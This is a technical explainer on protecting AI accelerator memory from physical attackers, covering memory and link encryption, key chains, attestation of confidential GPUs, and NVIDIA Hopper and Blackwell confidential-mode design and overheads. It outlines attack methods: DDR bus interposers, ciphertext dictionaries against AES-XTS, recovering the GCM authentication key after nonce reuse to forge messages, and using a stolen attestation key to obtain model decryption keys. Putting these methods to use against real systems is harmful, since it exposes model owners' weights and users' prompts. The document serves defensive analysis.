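# Protecting AI accelerator memory from physical probing, and how the protection fails when keys are lost or stolen

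## What a physical attacker can reach, and what encryption and keys must do

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), designed for the arithmetic of machine-learning models. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which often take up hundreds of gigabytes. While the accelerator runs the model, its memory chips hold the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers. Many organisations rent this hardware in data centres, where the operating company, its technicians or a thief can open the server. Anyone with that access might read, copy or change the memory's contents.

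Confidential computing refers to processor features meant to keep such people out. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines it as computing on data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. On servers, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which isolates a whole rented operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older design, SGX, isolates a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. GPU versions came later. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, credit NVIDIA with the first commercial one, in its Hopper generation, and note that it works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

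### Where the wires run

Model weights are encrypted on disk, so someone who steals the drive can't read them without the key. To run the model, the CPU reads the file into host memory and decrypts it there. A server's host memory consists of DDR modules, small boards of memory chips that plug into sockets. The wires between the modules and the CPU cross the motherboard, and a technician can remove a module by hand. For a confidential virtual machine, the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything it sends to the modules, so the plaintext exists only inside the CPU package.

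The weights then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its plug-in devices. A confidential virtual machine does not let outside devices read its private memory, so the GPU driver encrypts the weights a second time, under a key it shares with the GPU. The driver puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary host memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it.

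How an attacker can reach the memory depends on the kind the accelerator has. Large data-centre parts use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. *BOLT* (2025) contrasts ordinary memory, which the processor reaches over exposed circuit-board traces, with HBM, which connects through a slab of silicon inside the package. Chip makers call that slab an interposer, which is also the name of a tool attackers often use. Other accelerators use GDDR, memory chips that the maker solders to the card around the processor. Those wires lie outside the package, but there is no socket to exploit, so an attacker who wants to tap them has to solder to the board or lift a chip off it.

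According to *CloakLM* (2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode control which code may read the weights in HBM but store them there as plaintext. Wherever the weights are stored, they have to be plaintext in the processor's on-die memory, because the arithmetic units cannot multiply ciphertext.

Large models need several accelerators, and the links between them again run outside the chip package. *CloakLM* describes NVIDIA's NVLink as encrypted and authenticated between GPUs in the same confidential group. Servers with two CPUs are similarly exposed. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, note that Intel's CPU-to-CPU link runs outside the packages and "is therefore open to attack", so Intel added encryption to the link, with integrity and replay protection.

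| Location | Wires | Work needed to tap them | Usual protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory (DDR modules) | Motherboard, through a socket | Pull the module, insert a board | Encryption in the CPU's memory controller |
| CPU-to-CPU link | Motherboard | Probe or solder | Encryption with tamper detection |
| PCIe | Slot or connector | Plug in an instrument | Encryption with tamper detection |
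| GDDR | Accelerator card | Solder, or lift a chip | Differs by product |
| Links between accelerators | Boards and connectors | Probe or tap a connector | Encryption with tamper detection |
| HBM | Inside the package | Open the package | Access control, often no encryption |
| On-die memory | Inside the chip | Open the package and probe the silicon | None possible while computing |

### Attackers by their tools

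The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sorts attackers by who they are: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. But which wires are safe depends more on the attacker's tools than on who the attacker is.

The easiest physical attack is to remove a memory module from a machine and read the data still on it, which gives a single snapshot. A bus analyser records the signals on a connection while the machine runs, so an attacker can see how the data change over time. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, gives the analyser somewhere to attach. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* distinguishes passive interposers, which only copy the traffic, from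 active ones, which reroute it so that the processor reads from a different location than the one it requested. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for current DDR5 memory for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the running processor, for instance through its supply voltage, hoping to make it skip an instruction or a security check. The aim is usually to get a secret inside the chip rather than data on the wires. In the last kind of attack, the attacker opens the package and probes the silicon or the HBM connections. Gu and colleagues describe this as technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip, which is why NVIDIA excludes it from the attacks its design must withstand.

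The industry does not agree on where along this scale protection should end. The Confidential Computing Consortium puts "basic" physical attacks in scope, including bus monitoring, extraction of cold memory chips and malicious devices plugged into a port. It excludes chip scraping and electron-microscope probes, and acknowledges that makers differ over integrity and replay protection. The makers themselves commit to less protection against physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to the DDR5 work, AMD declined to provide mitigations because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel describes its server memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical capabilities.

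The consortium's definition therefore covers an interposer on a memory socket, but the products don't promise protection against one, so a buyer who reads only the definition will expect too much. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that in practice users must trust the place where the machine stands. ANSSI says a customer who fears targeted attacks by the cloud provider should choose another provider or buy hardware and guard it.

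### Three separate guarantees

People often say "encrypted" and mean three different things.

Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory or the wires does not learn the contents. For example, a thief who removes a chilled memory module and reads it gets only ciphertext.

Memory integrity means that the processor detects altered contents. Suppose a program keeps a debugging flag in memory, where zero means off and any other value means on. An attacker who cannot read the ciphertext can still overwrite it with arbitrary data. The processor then decrypts that data to a value that is almost certainly not zero, which turns debugging on. An integrity check catches the change before the program uses the value.

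Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose a program allows ten password attempts and keeps the remaining number in memory. An attacker records the ciphertext while the number is ten and restores it after every wrong guess. The processor wrote those bytes itself, so a check that only verifies authenticity will pass them. Gueron (2016) describes a worse case in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*. An attacker loads a forged enclave, records its memory image, later lets a legitimate enclave load, and replaces that enclave's memory with the recording. The forged code then runs while the processor reports the identity of the legitimate enclave.

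None of the three hides the pattern of activity. Gueron states that an observer of his design can still learn when memory changes and at which addresses. This matters somewhat for AI because a model's structure affects its memory traffic. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses, though they expect encrypted traffic to make this harder.

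### AES-XTS, and why repeated data shows

AES is the standard cipher. It takes a 16-byte block and a key and returns a scrambled 16-byte block, and the same key and input always give the same output. Used naively on memory, it would turn every block of zeros into the same ciphertext, and the pattern of the data would show through. AES-XTS is the fix that server processors mostly use. It encrypts a plaintext block P as

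`C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T`

where E_K1 is AES under a first key, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and T is a "tweak" that depends on where the block is. On a disk, in the notation of Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, the tweak for block j of sector N is

`T = E_K2(N) · α^j`

with K2 a second key. Multiplying by α amounts to shifting the bits along by one and correcting for the bit that falls off the end. In memory encryption the physical address takes the place of the sector and block numbers. To decrypt, the processor recomputes T from the address, so it has nothing extra to store or fetch. That is the attraction. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, and each memory access costs only a small delay.

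When the address and keys are fixed, T is constant, and the formula becomes a fixed, reversible scrambling of 16-byte blocks. Two ciphertexts at that address are therefore equal exactly when their plaintexts are equal. In Brož and Sedláček's example, the first block of the sector holds sixteen zero bytes, the tweak begins 6752ca5f, and the ciphertext begins 74a24eb9. If the owner writes something else there and then writes zeros again a week later, the ciphertext again begins 74a24eb9. Zeros in the next block, where the tweak begins 49a494bf, would produce a different ciphertext, but it would also be the same every time.

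Someone watching the bus can therefore tell whenever a location returns to an earlier value. An observer who can also get known values written to that location can build a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, describes an attack on AMD's SEV that used software alone to build such a dictionary for processor registers saved in memory. The dictionary is only practical where a block has few possible values. A block of model weights holds eight 16-bit values, which have far too many combinations to tabulate. Cryptographic code is more exposed because it often picks an entry from a short table according to a few bits of the secret key. An attacker is thus more likely to get the weights by stealing a key than by building a dictionary of them.

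The mode also does not prevent or detect alteration or replay. A changed ciphertext block decrypts to garbage without raising an error, and an old block put back in memory decrypts to its old value. In *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, Peng, Li and Zhang name the resulting attack classes: ciphertext replacement, ciphertext replay and ciphertext side channels. The observer with the dictionary is using a ciphertext side channel.

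AES-XTS is not broken, but its designers meant it for disks. The simplest threat to a disk, as Brož and Sedláček explain, is theft, where the thief sees one snapshot and the owner never writes to the disk again. NIST, the United States standards institute, approves AES-XTS for that setting in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, where Dworkin warns in the abstract that the mode does not authenticate the data. In September, NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft revision that still concerns storage devices and adds clearer limits on how much data one key may cover. Those limits guard against an unlikely collision, whose chance Brož and Sedláček estimate at about 2⁻⁴⁰ even for 256 TiB under one pair of keys. In contrast, writing the same data to the same address under the same keys always produces the same ciphertext.

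A running server exposes more than a stolen disk does, because an attacker with an interposer can watch the ciphertext as it changes. Johnson and colleagues at Intel acknowledged this limit in 2021, writing that the scheme could only mitigate hardware attacks in which the adversary sees the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data".

### AES-GCM, counters and trees

AES-GCM avoids the repetition by never encrypting two messages in the same way. The sender picks a number N that it has not used before with this key (a nonce) and encrypts the blocks P₁, P₂ and so on as

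`C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(N ‖ i+1)`

where ‖ means writing one number after the other. AES never touches the data here. It produces a stream of random-looking bits from the nonce and a block counter, and the sender combines that stream with the data. Send the same message twice and the two ciphertexts have nothing visible in common.

The sender adds a tag so that the receiver can detect tampering. To compute the tag, the sender treats the ciphertext blocks, plus a final block that records their length, as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret point H = E_K(0), and masks the result with E_K(N ‖ 1). The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker who changes a bit cannot work out the new tag without the key.

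This encryption is secure only if each nonce is unique. If a sender uses one twice with the same key, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the keystreams and get the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts. Reuse is easy to prevent on a link because both ends can keep count. Gu and colleagues found that each channel between NVIDIA's GPU and the confidential virtual machine keeps a counter for each direction and advances it after every operation, so a replayed message doesn't match the current counter value and fails its tag check.

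Authenticated encryption is harder to apply to memory than to links because memory has no sequence of messages. The processor may read billions of locations in any order, and each would need its own nonce and tag. These would have to be stored in the same untrusted memory, where an attacker could replace them and the data with older versions. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives this difficulty as the reason GCM is common in network protocols but rare in large protected memories. Current servers therefore use authenticated encryption for links and AES-XTS for host memory.

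Intel offers an optional integrity mode for memory. As *TME-Box* (2024) describes it, the mode stores a message authentication code (a short keyed checksum, like the GCM tag) for each 64-byte line. When a line fails the check, the processor returns a fixed pattern or raises an exception. The code detects altered lines, but if it doesn't cover a version number, an attacker can restore an old copy of a line along with its old code and still pass the check.

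Gueron's design for the original SGX closes that gap with counters and a tree. Each line has a version counter that goes up at every write, and the authentication code covers both the line and its counter. The counters also sit in untrusted memory, so a further code covers a group of counters together with one counter from the level above, and so on upwards until the top level is small enough to keep on the processor die. To read a line, the engine checks the codes from the line up to that root. An attacker can restore an old line with its old code and counter, but not the root, so a code somewhere along the path will fail to match. The engine then drops the data and locks the memory controller until the machine is rebooted. This is a version of the hash tree (or Merkle tree), in which each node holds a digest of the nodes beneath it and a single trusted value at the top secures the whole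 tree.

The tree gave all three guarantees, but only to a small memory. The protected region in Gueron's paper is 128 MB by default. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level of the tree multiplies the coverage by eight but adds memory accesses that compete with the program's own for bandwidth. Intel removed the tree for servers. *SecScale* (2024) reports that this increased enclave memory from 128–256 MB to 512 GB but made replay attacks possible. A large model would be far too big for the older design.

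### The chain of keys

All of these schemes assume that only the right party holds the key. Nearly all makers use a similar chain of keys, though the details vary.

The chain of keys starts with a fused secret, a key or seed that the maker writes permanently into the chip during manufacture. The device identity key, a long-lived private key unique to that chip, is either derived from this secret or stored beside it in the same fuses. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can later check that the chip is genuine. The device identity key is rarely used, mainly to sign a certificate for an attestation key, which signs statements about what the machine is running.

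According to Gu and colleagues, an NVIDIA GPU derives its attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware yields a different key. On Intel processors, a root key in the fuses yields a certification key for each processor, and that key certifies the attestation keys that Intel's signing enclaves create. Johnson and colleagues report that Intel keeps a copy of the root key because it needs one to issue the certificates. The secret therefore exists both in the processor and at Intel. ANSSI includes a fourth attacker, the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, because of risks like this.

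When a virtual machine connects to a GPU, the two sides negotiate a shared secret and derive the connection's session keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 32 session keys for an H100's bulk data transfers alone, with separate keys for each transfer engine, for each direction, and for user and system software.

The memory key is separate from the chain. In Gueron's engine, the hardware generates it at random at boot, and it never leaves the die. Similarly, each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. Nobody outside the chip needs the memory key, so it has no certificate and no backup.

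### Who receives the model

The owner of a valuable model sends the cloud machine an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the decryption key on a server elsewhere. The machine gets the key only if it passes attestation.

In outline, the machine requests the model key, and the owner's verifier replies with a random number so that an old report cannot be reused. The hardware then produces a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report contains the random number, measurements (cryptographic digests) of the loaded firmware and software, and a public key for a secure connection. The verifier follows the certificates from that signature up to its own copy of the maker's root certificate, checks with the maker that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If every check passes, the verifier sends the model key over the secure connection,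 and the weights become readable inside the TEE. ANSSI recommends tying decryption cryptographically to successful attestation in this way, but notes that the software to do it well is still immature.

The verifier checks only a signature and a list of digests, so its result is reliable only if the attestation key has stayed inside a genuine chip. An attacker who has extracted such a key can sign a report containing the expected digests on an ordinary, unprotected computer and receive the model key. The attestation key can come from any chip of an accepted type, including one bought second-hand and taken apart without time pressure, so the attacker does not need to tap the server that runs the victim's model. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere", because a verifier cannot distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from a genuine one.

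### Stolen keys and lost keys

A stolen key is one that someone else has copied. The rightful holder still has it and everything keeps working, so the theft can go unnoticed for a long time. The remedy is revocation, in which the maker or the verifier declares that nobody should accept the key any more, but this helps only once someone knows of the theft. A lost key is one that nobody has. The loss is obvious at once, because data stays locked or a chip can no longer prove its identity, but outsiders gain nothing from it.

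| Key | What a thief can do | What follows if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fused secret | Derive the keys that depend on it | The chip cannot re-create its identity |
| Device identity key | Certify false attestation keys | The chip cannot certify new attestation keys |
| Attestation key | Sign false reports and collect model keys | The chip derives or creates another |
| Session key | Read and forge one connection's traffic | Both sides reconnect |
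| Memory key | Read one machine's or virtual machine's memory until it restarts | The contents are gone, and the machine restarts |
| Model decryption key | Decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights | Encrypted copies are useless without another key or a plaintext original |

Precautions against losing a key tend to make theft easier, since every backup is one more thing to steal. Johnson and colleagues describe a compromise in Intel's multiprocessor servers. The processors generate common platform keys, then each encrypts its own copy under its own hardware key and stores it in flash memory. If one processor dies, the others can still access the data, and the copies in flash are useless without the processors. Data on disk involves the same trade-off. If its key is bound to one machine's hardware, the key is lost with that machine. A third party can instead hold the key and release it after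 attestation, but must then guard it. Designers want the memory key to be lost when the power goes off, so that any data left in the memory chips should be unreadable to everyone, including the owner.

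## NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs: unencrypted memory inside a sealed package

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs store data in HBM as plaintext, so they have no memory key. A server CPU has one and discards it when the power goes off, which makes any data left in the memory modules unreadable. Circuits on the GPU stop outside devices from reading the plaintext in HBM, and the package makes its wires hard to reach. The GPU encrypts data that leave the package over PCIe and, since the Blackwell generation, over NVLink.

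NVIDIA first sold this design in Hopper (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Microsoft describes a precursor in the A100, which could mark part of its HBM as protected and admit only authenticated, encrypted traffic.

### The protected region

In confidential mode, the GPU divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. The arithmetic units work on plaintext in the protected region at full speed. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the rules for memory access by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers on an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Once an arithmetic unit has used the protected region, any attempt it makes to access other memory causes a fault. A malicious program on the GPU therefore can't copy the weights to the unprotected region. Data cross the boundary mainly through the copy engines, circuits that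 encrypt whatever leaves the protected region and decrypt and check whatever enters.

Normally the host can also read the GPU's memory and control registers directly over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks direct access to the protected region and hides most of the registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every four-byte field in the H100's 16 MB register range, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. Their scan only read the fields, so it didn't test whether writing to them would have any effect.

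Similar barriers restrict access through the server's other GPUs and its maintenance ports. One GPU cannot directly read another's protected region over NVLink. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, states that confidential mode disables the JTAG debugging port and limits the server's management controller to general health data. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, whose readings could give clues about what a program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on.

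Because HBM is unencrypted, the GPU can't erase its contents by discarding a key and has to overwrite them. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), turning confidential mode on or off requires a reset, during which a lock blocks all access to the memory until the firmware has wiped it. The lock is meant to stop cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what the previous program left behind. If a firmware fault caused the wipe to be skipped, the next user could find plaintext in the memory.

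### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

When the confidential virtual machine starts, its GPU driver opens a session with firmware on the GPU's control processor. They use SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, and agree on a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a number g and a large prime p. The driver picks a secret number a and sends `g^a mod p`. The GPU picks its own secret b and sends `g^b mod p`. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get the shared secret `g^(ab) mod p`. Someone recording the PCIe traffic sees the two transmitted values but has no practical way to compute the shared secret from them.

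The exchange alone does not prove that the driver is communicating with the GPU. A device inserted in the PCIe slot could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt everything sent between them. The driver therefore needs the GPU's certificates and signed attestation report, and programs can run on the GPU only after these pass verification. This check depends on the identity key in the GPU's fuses staying secret.

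Both sides derive all their session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100: 32 for the copy engines, six for the control processor, and six for SEC2, a security processor on the GPU that verifies and decrypts commands. Using many keys limits what an attacker gains from any one of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, cannot access the keys, and that the GPU destroys them when it resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

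### Bounce buffers, and what a repeated number reveals

The driver encrypts the data it places in the bounce buffer with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key, and a copy engine decrypts it into the protected region. Gu and colleagues could not confirm this for weights and prompts, the most valuable data, because the NVIDIA software that moves them is closed-source. They inferred its behaviour from the keys it requested.

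In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored the CPU's decryption library while a B200 sent back 8.25 GiB of data. The library decrypted 8.44 GiB, as expected if the GPU encrypts all the bulk traffic it sends to the CPU.

Suppose the driver broke AES-GCM's rule against repeating a number by sending "YES" and later "NO." with the same key and number. Both messages would get the same keystream, which in this example begins 3A C1 07 in hexadecimal.

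| Message | Plaintext bytes | Ciphertext bytes |
|---|---|---|
| YES | 59 45 53 | 63 84 54 |
| NO. | 4E 4F 2E | 74 8E 29 |

Combining the two ciphertexts by exclusive-or (XOR) cancels the keystream and gives 17 0A 7D, the same three bytes as XORing the two plaintexts. An eavesdropper who knows that the first message was "YES" (59 45 53) can XOR those bytes with 17 0A 7D to get 4E 4F 2E, which is "NO." On a shared AI server, the known message might be a prompt that the attacker submitted, and the unknown one might be another user's prompt.

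Reuse also breaks the tag. For a message of one ciphertext block C, with L the block that records its length, the tag is

`T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E_K(N ‖ 1)`

If a second message of the same length has ciphertext C′ and tag T′ under the same number N, the last two terms cancel:

`T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′)·H²`

The attacker knows everything here except H. The multiplication is in a finite field where every non-zero value has an inverse and every value has exactly one square root, so the attacker can solve for H. Longer messages give an equation of higher degree, with several candidates for H to try. Because H depends only on the key, the attacker can then change any message sent under that key and correct its tag to match, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

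The counters on NVIDIA's channels prevent such reuse. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number sent with the message, so an attacker can't make it return to an earlier count. Gu and colleagues found that all the channels on one copy engine share keys but keep separate counters. This is safe only if two channels never reach the same count, and they do not explain how the driver ensures this.

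Each number is 96 bits long, so one key can cover about 2⁹⁶ messages, enough for about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. A restart that set the counter back to zero but kept the old key would be more dangerous. NVIDIA's design prevents this because a reset destroys the keys and the next session negotiates new ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software also replaces the key automatically and lets users change the policy. Replacing keys more often reduces the amount of traffic that a stolen key can unlock.

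### What the host can still see

The driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor through queues in shared host memory. Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 command types to recognise the driver's commands, then inspected the queues from the host's side. The host could not read the encrypted commands, but it could read the plaintext queue headers, including the sequence numbers and the pointers to the next message. It could also read the number of slots each message occupied, which for longer messages is often enough to identify the command.

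A malicious host could also change the pointers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues present this as a possibility but do not report having altered a computation this way.

SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected. One of them indicates that SEC2 has erased freed memory. A host that forged this signal could in principle make the driver treat the memory as erased before it is. The host can also learn something about a transfer's size from its timing, because transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer.

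None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue metadata as well. They tested an H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so newer drivers may behave differently.

### Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware

The bounce buffer is slow because the CPU encrypts the data in software. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured transfers to a B300 by the route that is normally fastest and found that confidential mode cut the speed from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in one test of a B200 and 3.5 GB/s in another. At 10 GB/s, filling the B200's 183 GB of memory takes about 18 seconds instead of three or four.

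Two standards are meant to replace the bounce buffer. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how the virtual machine establishes trust in the device. The CPU's security software checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, the CPU lets that GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the scheme.

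Giving the GPU direct access to private memory would improve security as well as speed. With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide whether to encrypt each kind of data, and Gu and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to leave something unprotected. The plaintext queue headers are an example. But with direct access, the virtual machine would have to fully trust the GPU, so a compromised GPU could do more harm.

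Nertney and Mandakolathur describe hardware encryption as an option on Blackwell with compatible parts in one place and as a future feature in another. Gu and colleagues checked the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver and found that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. In June, Verma and Drean were still waiting for the rest of the software.

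### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs exchange partial results many times for every token (roughly, a word) they produce. On Hopper, those results cross NVLink as plaintext. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA said in a presentation that it left NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, as available only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. The host assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, so no other tenant shares the links. The driver still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic. *CloakLM* describes NVLink as encrypted and authenticated, which fits Blackwell but not Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

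Someone who tapped the NVLink wires on a Hopper server would see the intermediate results that the GPUs compute from users' prompts. They would learn less about the weights, because those mostly stay in each GPU's memory once loaded.

NVIDIA's documents do not fully reflect this difference. In 2023, Nertney described tapping PCIe or NVLink as the easiest attack to picture, and said in response that the GPU has encryption engines on every path in and out. The 2025 edition no longer mentions NVLink in that example but still states that anything entering or leaving the GPU "must be encrypted", which is wrong for NVLink in Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

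Hopper and Blackwell also differ in whether the NVLink switches must be trusted. Verma and Drean explain that on Hopper they must be, and the switches can add up the GPUs' results as they pass through. Blackwell's switches receive only ciphertext, so they don't have to be trusted, but the GPUs must do the additions themselves.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic, because the GPU computes on plaintext. The slowdown comes from sending commands and data over the protected links, and its size depends heavily on the software.

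| Workload | GPUs | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned inference, 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200 | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Tuned inference, same model | 8 B200 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Standard inference software, 8-billion-parameter model | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Standard inference software, Kimi K2.6 | 8 B300 | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |
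| Training | 8 B200 | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 8 H200 or 8 B300 | 18–21% | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 8 H200 or 8 B300 | 30–32% | Verma and Drean |

Much of the loss in inference performance comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command on a B200. In a synthetic test that needed about 181 commands per token step, the step slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the commands in advance and replayed them with a single command, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it. The added time per command accounts for only about 2.2 milliseconds of the slowdown in the first test, so something else also added time.

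The GPU also has to send each new token to the CPU. Normally, the CPU queues this small copy and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 simultaneous requests to the 8-billion-parameter model, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. NVIDIA's patches move the copy to a separate thread. In a test of the patched software with a 72-billion-parameter model, the loss was at most 0.6% as the number of requests varied, but it was 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and answers.

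The two teams disagree about what slows NVLink down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encryption. They found that a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They also report that collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, lose about 10% of their bandwidth, though their figures for the most common such operation, 156 GB/s instead of 185, imply a loss closer to 16%. Verma and Drean ran the same kind of test on Hopper, where NVLink carries plaintext, and found that each exchange took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds, almost the same as the extra 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Encryption therefore can't explain most of the delay. Verma and Drean suspect the cause is bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

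Each team tested only a few machines. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells AI inference inside enclaves, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so neither team is disinterested.

### Which physical attacks NVIDIA counts

In the August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. They define neither term. The closest they come is stating a goal that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" must not leak data or code. Gu and colleagues give opening the package to probe HBM as an example of an out-of-scope attack. Fault injection is on neither list.

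NVIDIA controls only part of the protection it promises. The weights pass through the host's DDR memory on their way to the GPU, and in its white paper NVIDIA leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU's maker. NVIDIA lists DDR interposer attacks among those its customers are safe from, but AMD, whose encryption would have to stop them, puts physical attacks out of scope. A weakness on the CPU side can also let an attacker use a genuine GPU's attestation as their own.

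NVIDIA chose to leave HBM unencrypted. The designers judged that memory inside the package was safe from everyday physical attack tools, and they wanted the GPU to process data in HBM at full speed. They had asked for the confidential-computing features late in the H100's hardware development, which may have limited what they could add.

### Whether Blackwell or Rubin encrypts HBM

When NVIDIA revised its white paper in August 2025 to cover Blackwell, it announced encryption for NVLink but not for HBM. Verma and Drean state that HBM remains unencrypted. Some published accounts claim that Blackwell does encrypt HBM. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that confidential mode keeps model weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the mode encrypts covers PCIe copies, commands and NVLink, not HBM. They also state that they audited no security property.

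The white paper's reference to keys used to encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" may have caused confusion. Nearly the same sentence appears in the 2023 edition, which covers only the H100, and the H100's HBM is unencrypted, so the sentence can't be evidence that Blackwell added HBM encryption. The RTX PRO 6000 may also have caused confusion, because it is a Blackwell card that does encrypt its memory, but that memory is GDDR7 outside the package.

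Speed tests cannot show whether the memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the GPU's arithmetic, but that result fits either plaintext memory or an encryption engine fast enough to keep up. Better evidence comes from Verma and Drean's direct statement and from the fact that NVIDIA does not claim to encrypt the memory, though it would have good reason to advertise the feature. The HBM in Blackwell's data-centre GPUs is very probably unencrypted, as it is in Hopper.

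NVIDIA advertises that every bus is encrypted in Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Link encryption has more to protect there because NVLink connects the GPUs of a whole rack instead of a single server. But "every bus" may not include HBM, since the buses NVIDIA names in its 2025 goals, PCIe and DDR, both run outside the package. A buyer who needs encrypted HBM can look for a statement that names it.

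### What it would take to tap HBM

NVIDIA describes the H100 as a GPU chip and 80 GB of HBM3 on a single package, so there is no socket between them where an attacker could insert a board. The attacker would have to remove the cooler, open the package and make contact with wires in the slab of silicon beneath the chips. Each HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary DDR5 module, and the HBM3 lines are far finer than the traces on a circuit board. The GPU would also have to stay powered, cooled and working throughout, because its memory soon loses its contents without power.

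Gu and colleagues list published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including electromagnetic eavesdropping, cache attacks and code injection. None of these attacks reads HBM through its wires, and no such attack appears in NVIDIA's white papers either. The absence of published attacks is weak evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could do, since such a laboratory would have little reason to publish.

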